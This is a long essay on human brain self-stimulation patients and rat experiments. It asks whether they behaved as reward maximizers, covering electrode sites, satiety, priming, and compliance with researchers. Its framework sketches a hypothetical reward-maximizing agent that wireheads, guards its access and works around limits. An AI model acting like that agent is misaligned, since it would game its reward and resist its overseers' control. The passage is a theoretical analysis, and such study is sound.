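# Why human patients given brain self-stimulation buttons did not become reward maximizers

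## Patients, buttons and what reward maximizing would look like

In intracranial self-stimulation, an animal or a person operates a lever, button or dial that delivers electric current to its own brain. In 1953, James Olds and Peter Milner, two researchers at McGill University in Montreal, noticed that rats went back to the part of the apparatus where they had received current through an implanted electrode. They then taught rats to press a lever for short bursts of current. Such current can make the subject repeat whatever action delivered it, an effect researchers call brain stimulation reward. According to Macmillan's textbook illustration *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, some of Olds's rats pressed for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour.

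From the 1950s on, physicians put electrodes into the brains of people with severe illnesses and gave a small number of them a button to stimulate themselves. By most accounts, the patients pressed in bouts, pausing when they chose, and then turned to something else. This is a puzzle for anyone who concluded from the rat experiments that an animal with direct access to its own reward would want nothing else. But a few patients did become compulsive users, including a woman with an electrode in her thalamus who stimulated herself throughout the day, so an explanation of why the others stopped must also be consistent with her case.

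### The patients and their doctors

Most of the early human evidence comes from Robert Heath, the psychiatrist who founded the department of psychiatry and neurology at Tulane University in New Orleans. According to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, he wanted to find where in the brain mental disorders arose and perhaps cure them by stimulating those places. Baumeister's *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* (2000) covers three decades of the work, beginning in 1950, and roughly 100 patients. The program first targeted schizophrenia and later a variety of other conditions. HedWeb's *The Orgasmic Brain*, a web copy of a book extract, gives a figure of twenty-six patients for 1950 to 1952. Most came from the back wards of state hospitals, and the others had incurable epilepsy, intractable pain or Parkinson's disease. In 1963 the group published two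 papers on patients who controlled the current themselves, Bishop, Elder and Heath's *Intracranial Self-Stimulation in Man* and *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, in which Heath described two cases.

Heath identified his patients by code. B-7 had narcolepsy, which makes people fall asleep without warning, and B-10 had psychomotor epilepsy, whose seizures disturb awareness and behaviour. B-19, the subject of Moan and Heath's *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (1972), was 24, had temporal lobe epilepsy and had repeatedly gone into hospital for suicidal depression.

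The physiologist José Delgado also implanted electrodes in psychiatric and epileptic patients. *Physical Control of the Mind* (Delgado, 1969) describes three people with epilepsy who enjoyed stimulation of the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain. The researchers controlled the current, so these cases are evidence about how stimulation feels but provide little evidence about whether a person with a button can refrain from pressing it.

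Neurosurgeons also treated patients with chronic pain by placing electrodes in the thalamus, a relay station for sensation deep in the brain, and sending them home with working stimulators. *Thalamic stimulation for neuropathic pain* reports on eighteen patients with pain from nerve damage. Fourteen got enough relief for the surgeons to implant the whole system for long-term use, and twelve of those continued to get complete or partial relief from regular stimulation. The compulsive thalamic case came from the same kind of treatment.

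These illnesses complicate the comparison with rats, because the current often helped with patients' symptoms, which healthy rats don't have. Delgado wrote that pressing the button greatly relieved the narcoleptic man's illness. Pressing to stay awake or to dull pain is close to taking medicine, and the number of presses doesn't show how much a patient pressed for that reason and how much because the stimulation itself was rewarding.

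### Where the electrodes lay and what a press delivered

The main lesson of the animal work, which Olds had drawn by *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (1958), was that the site of the electrode determines whether the current rewards or punishes. Heath concentrated on the septal region, an area low in the middle of the front of the brain. His "septal" sites were close to the nucleus accumbens, which plays a large part in motivation, and may have included it. Delgado's three patients had electrodes in the temporal lobe, one of them in the amygdala. The pain surgeons, who were not looking for a pleasure site, aimed for the sensory nucleus of the thalamus, where current produces tingling in the painful part of the body.

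Strongly rewarding sites were rare in people. Delgado cites a tally from sixty-five patients with schizophrenia or Parkinson's disease, who had 643 electrode contacts between them, mainly in the front part of the brain. At 360 contacts the patients became relaxed, felt well or grew a little sleepy. At 31 they were in a clearly better mood and sometimes wanted more. Only eight contacts, about one in eighty, produced euphoria beyond normal limits and a plain wish for more. About two hundred were unpleasant and brought on anxiety, sadness or fear, and another 38 were pleasant on some occasions and unpleasant on others. Patients with buttons had better odds than these because researchers chose which contacts to wire to them. B-7 could choose among several points that the researchers had selected. Still, with so few strongly rewarding sites, it is unsurprising that many people with electrodes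 in their brains never showed anything like a rat's enthusiasm for stimulation.

The equipment also differed. On some devices, each press delivered a brief train of rapid pulses, and the patient had to press again for more. Others ran continuous current, and the patient adjusted its strength with a dial. Physicians set a maximum current, and some devices had a lockout, a period after each press when further presses had no effect.

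Lockouts and continuous current can make a press count a poor measure of how strongly a patient wants stimulation or how much they receive. A rat pressing 5,000 times an hour gets a burst every 0.7 seconds. A lockout of even a few seconds would make that rate impossible for a person, however strong the urge. With continuous current, a patient may turn the dial to its limit once in the morning and receive the maximum all day, so a low count can accompany heavy use. For those devices, the hours with the current on and its strength are a better measure.

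### Three predictions

A reward maximizer is an agent whose goal is the reward signal itself, so it gives up other aims whenever doing so yields more of the signal. The reward signal is the quantity that strengthens preceding behaviour, either a number in a learning algorithm or its presumed counterpart in the brain. If "reward" instead meant anything a person cares about, every choice would maximize it and no patient could count as evidence either way. An electrode might plausibly raise a signal defined by its effect on behaviour, so one can ask whether the patient was seeking it. Getting the signal directly, without doing what it was meant to reward, is called wireheading.

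Suppose an hour of pressing the button brings an amount *b* of the reward signal, and the best alternative use of the hour brings *a*. A reward maximizer presses while *b* is greater than *a* and stops when it is smaller. If the effect of the current fades with repetition, *b* can fall below *a*, and even a perfect maximizer will stop, so a pause is weaker evidence against reward maximizing than it looks. A patient who stops while the current is still more rewarding than any available alternative would be stronger evidence against it. Recognizing that case requires a measure of *b* other than the pressing itself, such as how much work or discomfort the patient will accept for another burst.

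A reward maximizer would also give up any competing goal that doesn't help it keep pressing the button. A far-sighted one would eat, sleep and stay on good terms with the doctors so that it could press for longer, so ordinary self-care is consistent with reward maximizing. A patient who gives up stimulation for something that will never make up for the lost reward signal, such as a relative's welfare, is not acting as a reward maximizer.

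Finally, a reward maximizer would protect its access to the device. It would resist anyone who came to take the device, work around the limit on the current and stock up on batteries. This is probably the most informative prediction to test in patients, because people can plan and argue in ways that a rat in a box cannot. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a patient for whom the evidence is mixed even on this prediction. According to the passage quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), she tampered with the stimulator to get a stronger current, but at times she begged for limits on her own access.

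### Who ended the session

Checking any of this requires knowing who ended each session. A patient has stopped if he puts the button down while it still works and nobody is waiting to collect it. If a researcher unplugs the equipment or the unit reaches a preset limit, the session shows only the minimum time he would have continued. B-19 pressed his septal button 1,200 times in one three-hour period and protested every time the staff took the unit away, according to Heath, as quoted in Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*. Because the staff ended those sessions, they are no evidence that he would have stopped on his own.

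When a patient stops pressing the button after the current has gone off, psychologists call it extinction, the decline of a learned response once it no longer brings the reward. Reward maximizers should show it, but so should nearly every other learner. Stopping is evidence against the idea that patients wanted the signal above all else only if they chose to stop while the current was still available.

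### Five explanations

Five explanations of why most patients stopped are worth testing. They do not exclude one another, and different ones may hold for different patients.

| Explanation | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak or unpleasant effects.** At most sites the current felt mild, mixed or bad, so there was little to chase. | Patients neglect the weak sites and press persistently at the strong ones. | Patients walk away from a site that they still describe as intensely pleasant. |
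| **Wanting without pleasure.** The current produced an urge to press again with little enjoyment, and the urge faded soon after the last burst. | Fast pressing goes with flat or irritable descriptions, and patients feel little craving after a break. | Reported pleasure rises and falls with the pressing rate, or craving lasts for days. |
| **Satiety.** The pull of the current fell as patients took more of it and recovered after a rest. | Pressing slows within a bout and picks up again later at the same current. | Pressing stays steady until someone removes the button. |
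| **Social setting.** Patients pressed and stopped as they believed the staff expected. | Pressing follows the instructions, or continues when researchers secretly switch the current off. | The same pattern appears over weeks at home with nobody watching. |
| **The patients' own values.** Patients cared about other things and treated the button as a tool. | Patients stop while the pull is still strong, and can say what they stopped for. | Patients stop only once the pull has gone, or let the things they cared about slide. |

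Delgado's tally is good initial evidence for the weak-effects explanation. It also provides some evidence for satiety. At three of the 643 contacts, patients enjoyed the stimulation at first, then felt completely satisfied and wanted no more for a time. But satiety would have to be far more common than that to explain the general pattern.

The idea of wanting without pleasure comes from the psychologist Kent Berridge, who distinguishes the motivational pull toward a reward (wanting) from the pleasure of having it (liking). In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* he argues that pleasure depends on a small and fragile brain circuit, whereas wanting depends on a larger and more robust one. If he is right, an electrode placed near these circuits is more likely to produce an urge than pleasure. This is compatible with what Heath concluded decades earlier from his two 1963 patients, that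 people will stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. The distinction explains less well why patients stopped, because an urge that doesn't need pleasure to sustain it might just as easily trap a person, as the compulsive cases suggest it sometimes did.

The social explanation concerns demand effects, in which subjects act on what they believe the experimenter expects. Learned meaning can matter even when nobody is trying to please a doctor. *Brain Stimulation, Experience, and Behavior* reports an experiment in which monkeys and cats variously ignored, avoided or sought self-stimulation before the researchers had made it a signal for anything. The animals' responses did not correlate significantly with the electrode's location. Prior preferences influenced the responses, which could reverse as the stimulation took on a different meaning for the animal. This is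 hard to reconcile with Olds's rule that everything depends on the electrode's site. However, the current was close to the threshold of detection, and a stronger one might have left less room for learning.

Weak effects and satiety are both compatible with reward maximizing, since a maximizer would also stop pressing a button that did little or whose effect wore off. If those two explain all the stopping, we learn very little about the patients' goals from it. Only the explanation that patients stopped because of their values contradicts the reward-maximizing hypothesis, and it is the hardest to establish because it requires a patient who feels a strong pull to press the button and declines.

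### Limits of the record

The evidence is thin. Only a few of the hundred or so Tulane patients appear in the published work on self-stimulation, and later discussion relies heavily on B-7, B-10 and B-19. There were more pain patients, but their doctors were measuring pain relief. Doctors also tend to publish striking cases, so they may never have reported a patient who tried the button twice and lost interest, or an unremarkable user who slowly increased the dose.

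Nearly everything known about how these patients behaved comes from the people who implanted the electrodes, and they had a treatment to defend. Baumeister found that for almost twenty years, accounts in professional journals and the popular press praised the Tulane program, with rare exceptions. Sharp public criticism began only in the early 1970s. Moan and Heath reported pleasure and euphoria in patient B-19, but Berridge reviewed the records in 2004 and, according to Gizmodo, doubted that the man enjoyed the stimulation as much as his button pressing implied.

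Much of the work also predates modern standards for consent and for clinical trials. B-19 was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part, and patients from the back wards of a state hospital could not easily refuse. This was unethical, and it also weakens the evidence, because a person who depends on the experimenter for care, company or release may press the button, stop pressing it or report pleasure for reasons unrelated to the current.

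## Rat experiments: electrode site and whether the animal stopped

Researchers could leave a rat's lever working for two days without a break, then slice its brain to see exactly where the electrode had been, neither of which was possible with Heath's patients. These experiments show that rats press tirelessly at some electrode sites, as in popular accounts, but slow down after a while at others.

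### What Olds and Milner did

*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954), the first formal report, covered fifteen male rats. According to the revision notes in SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, the electrodes were in different brain regions, and each lever press sent 0.5 to 5 volts to the brain. Each day the lever delivered current for three hours and then did nothing for half an hour. The researchers recorded whether the rat pressed the lever at least once in each 30-second interval.

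The four rats with septal electrodes pressed the lever in 75–92% of the intervals while the current was on and in 6–21% while it was off. At other sites the current had little effect. Two rats with electrodes in a relay for hearing never pressed while the current was on but pressed in 21–31% of the intervals while it was off, so they were presumably avoiding the current.

The septal percentages are too coarse to show whether the rats pressed constantly. A rat that pressed once every half-minute, or 120 times an hour, would have scored 100%. Three hours is also too short to show whether a rat would eventually have stopped.

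### Rates by site

Olds went on to map the brain by pressing rate. For *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, he limited each burst to half a second, so that a rat had to let go and press again for more. Without any current, rats pressed about 25 times in their first hour and five times an hour or fewer after that, which makes even 200 presses an hour a clear sign of reward. In a roughly random sample of 76 electrodes, rats worked for the current at 36 and avoided it at 11. The rates varied enormously:

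| Electrode site | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| Midbrain, near the interpeduncular nucleus | up to 7,000 |
| Back of the hypothalamus | often about 5,000 |
| Preoptic area, just in front of the hypothalamus | about 3,000 |
| Front of the hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Front of the forebrain | about 200 |

The hypothalamus is a small structure at the base of the brain that helps to control hunger, thirst and hormones. *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, a review from the University of Michigan in the mid-1960s, calls the fibre pathway along its outer edges the "focus" of the self-stimulation effect and the surrounding regions, including much of the forebrain, the "field". Rats pressed up to 10,000 times an hour at the focus and about 500 times an hour in the field. Stimulation at the focus made them more active, whereas stimulation in the field often calmed them. Angermeier and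 Neill, summarizing earlier work in *Biophysics of Intracranial Self-Stimulation*, report that septal stimulation lowered heart rate and blood pressure, while rats stimulating the hypothalamus had a faster heartbeat.

Rats with electrodes in the upper septal region pressed about 500 times an hour once the current crossed a threshold, and they kept to that rate even at fifteen times the threshold. Olds inferred that only a narrow band of cells there was rewarding and that a stronger current spread into neutral tissue. At the back of the hypothalamus, a stronger current reached more rewarding cells, and the rats pressed faster. If the human septal region is like the rat's, a doctor could not have made a septal electrode work like a hypothalamic one by raising the current.

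### A day or two at the lever

When Olds let rats press for an hour a day, they kept up a steady rate throughout the hour, for as many days or months as he tested them. A rat with an electrode at the back of the hypothalamus did this at about 5,000 presses an hour, and one with an electrode just below the septal region did it at about 750. Hour-long sessions therefore don't show whether a rat would stop if given more time.

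When Olds left rats in the box for 24 or 48 hours, how long they kept pressing depended on the electrode site. Rats with hypothalamic electrodes pressed for as long as they physically could. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes in the telencephalon, the forward part of the brain that includes the septal region, slowed down early and sharply. One septal rat pressed about 1,000 times an hour when it had the lever for one hour a day, but only about 1,000 times in the whole day when it had the lever for 24 hours.

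Olds concluded that the rats with electrodes in the telencephalon showed genuine satiation. The daily sessions support his conclusion, because a rat that could press 1,000 times in an hour could do it again the next day, after a rest. Press counts can't show whether the rats lost interest or the stimulated tissue stopped responding to the current, but in either case they stopped by themselves while the lever still worked.

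The popular picture is accurate for the hypothalamus, except that even the 26-hour rat slept when it was exhausted. It is wrong for the septal region, where Heath put most of his effort.

Rats pressed even less persistently at some septal sites. Panksepp (1967), in *A study of relations between intracranial self-stimulation and operant behavior*, describes Brady's finding that rats with certain septal electrodes pressed only when thirsty and stopped abruptly once they had drunk enough. Hunger also increased pressing at many hypothalamic and forebrain sites, and male sex hormones increased it at others. At one site in the caudate nucleus, a large structure deep in the forebrain, a castrated rat pressed well while it had testosterone in its blood and not at all without it, even at more than three times the current. The reward value of a given electrode can therefore change with the animal's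 bodily state, and a patient's could have varied from day to day for reasons nobody recorded.

### Food or current

The other famous result is that rats starve themselves for stimulation. Olds's first rat showed a hint of this. He withheld food from it for 24 hours, then put it in a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms and stimulation halfway along the right one. The rat learned to go to the halfway point and never went on to the food.

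Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, had rats choose between a lever for food and a lever for brain stimulation. Olds describes an experiment of this design in Caltech's *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*. Rats had access to a food lever for 45 minutes a day, just long enough to eat what they needed to stay healthy. When the experimenters added a second lever for brain stimulation, the rats gave up food almost entirely and would have died if the experimenters had not stepped in. Panksepp cites this as an effect of lateral hypothalamic stimulation and says it depended on where the electrode was.

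The experiment is strong evidence that a rat can choose the current over food when it can't have both, but weaker evidence that a rat can never get enough of the current. A rat that can eat only during one 45-minute window will starve if it prefers the lever for 45 minutes at a time, and most rewarding electrodes can keep a rat pressing for that long. The design does not let the rat press first and eat later, as a patient with a portable stimulator could.

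Panksepp tried the reverse, pumping fluid directly into the stomachs of four rats while they pressed for stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus. Every fifth press delivered a small dose. Two rats kept pressing regardless. One was still pressing after 59 millilitres of sugar solution, which had increased its body weight by 21%, and was dead the next morning. The other two began taking breaks of two minutes or more, one after 22 millilitres of milk and the other after 9, but pressed as fast as before between breaks. Panksepp had aimed all four electrodes at the same structure, so it is also too simple to say that hypothalamic rats never satiate, at least when their stomachs are full.

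According to *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962), every rat that ate when experimenters stimulated its lateral hypothalamus also pressed at a high rate for the same stimulation. If reward comes from relieving hunger, a current that makes a rat eat as if hungry should be unpleasant. The rats pressed for it anyway, which was an early sign that wanting and liking might be separate, as Berridge later argued.

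### Priming and the end of a bout

Olds described a test of his first lever-pressing rat in 1956, in a passage reprinted in HedWeb's *James Olds*. The rat was pressing about once every five seconds. After half an hour, Olds switched off the current, and the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. When he turned the current back on and gave the rat one shock without a lever press, it immediately started pressing again.

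At one press every five seconds, seven presses take roughly 35 seconds. Rats that press for food generally take longer to give up, which is odd if the current is the stronger reward. The free shock, which psychologists call priming, suggests an explanation. Deutsch and Howarth, whose main paper appeared in 1963, argued that each burst of current reinforces the press that produced it and also creates some of the motivation for the next press. That motivation fades quickly.

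Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that a burst leaves an urge that halves every ten seconds, and that the rat goes to the lever only while at least a quarter of the urge remains. A rat that presses every second keeps renewing the urge and never gets near the limit. If a noise distracts it or it stops to groom for 25 seconds, the urge falls below a quarter and the rat does not go back, even though the lever still works. The bout ends without satiation or anything we would call a decision. The next bout begins when the rat happens to step on the lever or an experimenter gives it a free shock. If the experimenter instead switches off the current, the urge falls to a quarter in 20 seconds, and the rat quits after however many presses it can fit into that time.

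If the urge simply fades, as this account holds, the time since the last burst should matter, not the number of unrewarded presses. A rat that can't reach the lever for a while after the current goes off should therefore have lost interest by the time it gets the lever back. Ordinarily, an animal gives up because it learns from unrewarded presses that the lever no longer works. Howarth and Deutsch reported the predicted loss of interest without unrewarded presses, which became known as extinction without responding.

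Herberg instead attributed the quick extinction to training. He showed that rats gave up faster the more often they had been through extinction, and he argued that the long, unvarying runs of stimulation in a typical session had the same effect. Stein proposed that the end of a pleasant burst produces an unpleasant rebound, and that the rat presses to get rid of it. Stein's theory also predicts that rats will press in bouts, because a rat that waits until the rebound passes has no more reason to press.

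Panksepp's second set of experiments suggests that the phenomenon may not be specific to electrical stimulation. He fitted rats with tubes so that each press delivered food directly into the mouth. These rats learned and gave up quickly, responded to priming and showed extinction without responding, much like rats working for current. The resemblance was closest in rats that had free access to food the rest of the time and so pressed for food they enjoyed but did not need. People who have a button but no hunger that the current would satisfy are in a similar position.

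However, a fading urge cannot be the whole explanation, because rats also remember that the current is rewarding. In a maze that led to a stimulation lever, rats took more than 100 seconds on their first run on day one, about 50 on day two, 30 on day three and 12 on day four. They had received no stimulation since at least the day before each of these runs, so there was no recent burst to create an urge. Panksepp notes that the rats still ran more slowly on the first trial of a day than on the last trial of the day before, as one would expect if priming adds something to a lasting memory. Kornblith, working in Olds's laboratory, gave rats two seconds of stimulation in the part of an enclosure they liked least. It often became their favourite part, and the change could last for seven days. Pliskoff and colleagues got rats to work on a schedule that gave them access to a stimulation lever only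 once every 30 minutes, by which time any urge from the last burst should have faded.

The most plausible reading is that memory brings the animal back to the lever and priming keeps it pressing once it has started. Two of Panksepp's stomach-loaded rats seem to show priming and satiation together. When they stopped, a few free bursts of stimulation got them pressing again, but each new stretch was shorter than the one before.

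When a patient stops pressing a working button, sometimes the only reason may be that an interruption lasted longer than the urge to press. But people are much better than rats at remembering that the button is in their pocket, so priming should explain less about why a patient stays away for hours than about why a single run of presses ends.

### What a rat will pay

Pressing rate is a poor guide to how much an animal values the current, partly because a strong burst can slow the rat down. As the charge per burst increased, Angermeier and Neill's one rat pressed in short clusters with longer gaps, and at high charges it tried to get away from the lever. Hodos and Valenstein showed that changing the time between presses, or the number of presses required for a burst, could reverse the ranking of two stimuli. A better method is to measure what the animal will give up or endure to get the current.

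Olds used an electrified floor to measure how strongly rats wanted the stimulation. A rat could take three bursts at one lever, then had to cross a grid that shocked its feet to get three more at another. Well-fed rats with some electrodes tolerated far more painful shocks than rats deprived of food for 24 hours would accept for food. Olds estimated in 1958 that the drive for stimulation was at least twice as strong as a day's hunger, and in the later Caltech article he wrote that the rats tolerated four times as much shock as the hungry rats did for food. Other rats pressed one lever as many as 100 times to get access to a second lever that delivered the current.

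Peter Shizgal of Concordia University in Montreal and others turned this into a systematic study of trade-offs. As described by Shizgal, in *Brain Stimulation Reward*, their model has several steps. A burst makes a number of nerve cells fire. The brain adds up the firings over a short time and converts the total into a subjective intensity, though not in a straight line. It then combines the intensity with how likely the reward is and how much work it costs, and compares the result with the value of whatever else the animal could be doing. If we let cost simply divide the reward, the payoff from the lever is

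*b* = *pI* / *C*

where *I* is the intensity, *p* the probability that a press delivers the burst and *C* the cost of getting it. This is the same *b* that a reward maximizer compares with *a*, its best alternative. An experimenter who raises *C* step by step until the rat goes off to do something else has found the point where the two are equal, which gives a measure of the reward that doesn't depend on how fast the rat can move its paws.

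The brain seems to weigh the current on the same scale as ordinary rewards. Green and Rachlin found that stimulation of the pathway along the hypothalamus was as good an economic substitute for food and water as food and water were for each other. Conover and Shizgal found that the stimulation both competes with the reward from a sweet drink and adds to it. Food in the gut reduces the value of sugar much more than that of the current, presumably because the current bypasses the mouth and stomach and leaves nothing in the body to signal fullness.

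A rat that presses to exhaustion in a bare box is then less surprising, because its *a* is close to zero when the box contains little besides a lever. The food-choice experiments raised *a* considerably and rats still chose the current at some electrode sites, so an empty environment can't explain everything. But nearly every patient had richer alternatives than any of these rats, if only conversation or a meal, and these would have outweighed a weak or fading *b* sooner.

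Effort also affects how soon monkeys stop. Rolls, Burton and Mora (1980), in *Neurophysiological Analysis of Brain-Stimulation Reward in the Monkey*, remark that squirrel monkeys are slow to give up after the bar stops delivering stimulation, but that they press more slowly and quit much sooner if the bar is at the limit of their reach.

### Which neurons carry the effect

An electrode excites whatever lies near its tip, including fibres that are only passing through, which is the main reason it took so long to identify the cells responsible for self-stimulation. Optogenetics largely solves this problem because researchers can insert a gene that makes one chosen type of nerve cell respond to light, and then activate those cells through an optical fibre.

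The obvious candidates were the midbrain neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger closely involved in motivation. In 2011 Adamantidis and colleagues could train mice to press for light that activated these cells only by delivering food with it, and the mice kept pressing at a low rate when the food stopped. Kim and colleagues got mice to poke their noses into a hole for the light, also at a low rate. Then Witten and colleagues, also in 2011, found that rats worked vigorously and persistently for it. Mice will also work for light on fibres that run from other parts of the forebrain to the nucleus accumbens and excite cells there.

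Many researchers took this to confirm that the electrode excites non-dopamine fibres, which excite dopamine neurons, which produce the reward. *Heretical thoughts about the role of dopamine neurons*, a McGill University lecture abstract, argues against this. When researchers vary the strength of the stimulation and the work required to earn it, and measure how hard animals work, the results for electrical and optical stimulation don't fit a single chain. The two may produce similar behaviour through separate routes that meet only near the end. If so, more than one kind of signal can make an animal press a lever repeatedly, and it is harder to tell which kind an electrode in a patient's brain was producing.

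### Septal rats and septal patients

Rats with septal electrodes are a fairer comparison for Heath's patients than the rat they are often compared with, which pressed for 26 hours with an electrode in its hypothalamus. The patients differed much less from the septal rats. B-19 pressed 1,200 times in three hours, or 400 times an hour, close to the 500 or so that Olds recorded in the upper septal region. That is also more than Olds's satiating septal rat pressed in an entire day, so at least one patient was, if anything, harder to satisfy. I would not rely on these figures, since burst length and current strength differed, but they give no reason to think that people resisted a stimulus that rats could not.

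Heath's electrodes lay in or near the nucleus accumbens, where a small displacement can change whether an animal works for the current. Rolls and colleagues aimed an electrode at the accumbens in each of two rhesus monkeys. One monkey worked for the current and the other, whose electrode had ended up slightly too low, did not. The effective electrode activated 65 of the hypothalamic neurons they recorded from, and the ineffective one activated two. Heath could not confirm the exact placement by examining his patients' brains under a microscope while they were alive, so two patients with electrodes nominally in the same place may have had very different experiences of the button.

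People may also have fewer rewarding sites than rats. Almost half of Olds's 76 electrodes supported self-stimulation, but in the tally Delgado cited, patients wanted more stimulation at only a few dozen of 643 contacts. The species difference is probably smaller than it looks, because most of those contacts were toward the front of the brain, where rats also press slowly, and because the doctors recorded mood and remarks instead of lever presses.

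One patient fits poorly with the rule that the electrode site decides whether the animal stops. The woman who stimulated herself all day had her electrode in the sensory part of the thalamus. Olds found rewarding sites along the midline of the thalamus, but his map does not mark its sensory relay as a site where animals press without limit. Either the current spread to other tissue, or something about her pain, her history or the device itself made her keep pressing when the site alone would not have.

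## Laboratory sessions: pressing with the current on and off

When Olds switched off the current, his rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. Bishop, Elder and Heath switched off the current while a man at Tulane was pressing a lever to stimulate his own brain. He pressed as many as 2,000 more times at the same speed, and stopped when they told him to.

This result makes it hard to tell from laboratory sessions how much patients wanted the current. Unlike a rat, which presses because of what the lever does, a patient may press because a doctor has sat him in front of a lever, and stop because the doctor seems to have finished. The social explanation is therefore most plausible for sessions that researchers set up, watched and ended.

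### Two thousand presses on a dead lever

The man had one lever, and he pressed it steadily for stimulation at various places in his brain. In a passage from their 1963 paper that later writers have quoted, Bishop and colleagues reported that they could then turn the current off without changing how fast he pressed.

Unlike the rats' pressing, this man's did not depend on whether the current was on or off, so his rate can't have measured how rewarding the current was. With this set-up, the researchers would have learned very little from comparing his rates at two electrodes or at two strengths of current.

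Priming doesn't explain why he kept pressing. 2,000 presses take four hours at 500 an hour, the fastest rate Heath recorded for B-19, and a little over half an hour at one a second. In either case, the urge that Deutsch and Howarth proposed in rats would have faded long before he finished.

People in general also stop responding when reinforcement ends. *The operant conditioning of human motor behavior* describes experiments in which student experimenters reinforced a wide variety of responses in human subjects. Once the reinforcement stopped, the subjects' responding followed the expected extinction curves, dying away much as an animal's does. The experimenters had far fewer failures after they changed the procedure so that subjects had to respond to the stimulus meant as the reinforcer. A person busy carrying out an instruction may hardly attend to a mild current, which would then have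 little chance to control his behavior.

The man's history with the lever could also matter. Animals rewarded only occasionally keep responding much longer after the rewards stop than animals rewarded every time, because they are used to unrewarded presses. If the researchers had often changed or interrupted the current, the man could have learned that periods without reward end. That would explain some persistence, but it less easily explains why his rate did not drop at all, and it doesn't explain why an instruction ended the pressing.

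The three researchers returned to the subject in *Attempted control of operant behavior in man with intracranial self-stimulation* (Bishop, Elder and Heath, 1964), a chapter in *The Role of Pleasure in Behavior*, which Heath edited. In this kind of research, an experimenter controls a response if changing its consequences changes how often the subject makes it. By that definition, the experimenters' instructions controlled the man's pressing on the single lever, but the current did not.

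The 1963 paper nonetheless became a standard citation for the claim that brain stimulation reward exists in people. *On the neural computation of utility* cites it in a list of species showing the effect, from goldfish to humans. It illustrates the effect with a rat that has learned to expect no more current in the goal box of a maze. When the experimenter removes the barrier, the rat sniffs at the slot, lies down and yawns. A man who presses a lever 2,000 times with the current off does not behave like this rat, so he is not an example of the effect as illustrated there. He may still have found the current rewarding, but the researchers needed a different test to show it. They described the observation as coming from their "earliest work with a single lever", which suggests that they later used more than one.

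### The tray of food

The claim that hungry patients passed up food for the button seems to come from the same experiments. While a subject who had not eaten for seven hours was pressing the button, Bishop and colleagues brought in an attractive tray of food. He glanced at it repeatedly but did not pause. He later indicated that he had known he could stop and eat.

So the story is true of one man. But he kept pressing at the same rate after the researchers turned off the current, with the tray still there. When they told him to stop, he "ate heartily".

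A little algebra shows how much this changes the meaning of the story. As before, let *b* be what pressing earns him from the current and *a* the value of the best alternative, here the meal. Add a term *s* for whatever he gets from doing what the researchers seem to want. With the current on, he keeps pressing if

*b* + *s* > *a*

and with the current off, he keeps pressing if

*s* > *a*.

He kept pressing whether the current was on or off, so *s* alone was larger than *a*, and the first inequality would have held even if *b* had been zero. His refusal of the food is therefore fairly good evidence that taking part in an experiment can outweigh a missed meal, but it is not evidence that he wanted the stimulation more than he wanted to eat.

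This objection applies less strongly to the rats' choice of current over food. Rats usually stop pressing within a minute or so when the lever delivers no current, and nobody has asked them to press it.

His remark that he could have stopped seems to be evidence that he was not merely obeying. If he felt free to eat, he must have had his own reason to carry on, but that reason need not have been the current. A man whose doctors bring in an appetizing meal halfway through a task might well guess that they are testing his concentration and take some pride in passing. He was also speaking to the people who had run the session, and a patient would find it hard to tell them that he had felt he had no choice.

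A reward maximizer would instead have kept testing the lever for a while in case the current came back, and then eaten. The man's behaviour is a poor fit for the idea that he valued the signal above everything else, and an equally poor fit for the idea that he gave it up for something he valued more, since by the end he had no signal to give up.

### What switching off the current can settle

An extinction test, in which the current is switched off, is good at detecting pressing that doesn't depend on the current. If pressing falls, though, the test is much less useful for explaining why the patient pressed.

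A patient who stops pressing soon after the researchers cut the current may have wanted the current and lost interest without it. But if the current made him feel warm or alert, he would also notice when the feeling went, and he might stop because he thought the equipment had failed or the experiment was over. The test is blind only if the patient can't tell the two conditions apart, and patients can tell a strongly rewarding current from no current. A better control would be a second current that he could feel equally well, at a site with no rewarding effect.

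Continued pressing is ambiguous too. The man with the tray may have enjoyed the current while it lasted, but we can't infer this from his pressing rate because he would have pressed at that rate anyway.

Other changes to a session would separate the two motives better:

| Change to the session | If the patient presses to comply | If he presses for the current |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers secretly switch off the current. | He keeps pressing until someone tells him to stop. | He gives up, or presses now and then to check. |
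| They add a second lever that does nothing. | He uses both, or follows any hint about which one to press. | He settles on the live lever and moves when they swap the two. |
| They tell him to press only if he feels like it, and leave the room. | He soon finds something else to do. | He goes on for as long as the current is worth having. |
| They take away a lever that still works. | He hands it over. | He objects. |

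Bishop and colleagues' subject matches the compliance column in the first row. B-19 is very important to the argument because he matches the other column in the last row.

Demand effects can also distort what patients report feeling, although modern evidence on this is fairly reassuring. Doctors gave 148 sham stimulations, with no current, to neurosurgical patients with brain electrodes, and in 93% of the trials the patients correctly reported no effect. Eleven patients reported a false effect once each, and the other three-quarters never did. However, these patients were undergoing stimulation as part of routine clinical care, and the doctors asked them only to say what they noticed. Heath's patients depended far more on their doctors, and it is easier to press a lever on request than to make up a feeling. The man with the tray is an example of how far that kind of cooperation can go.

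### Patient B-19

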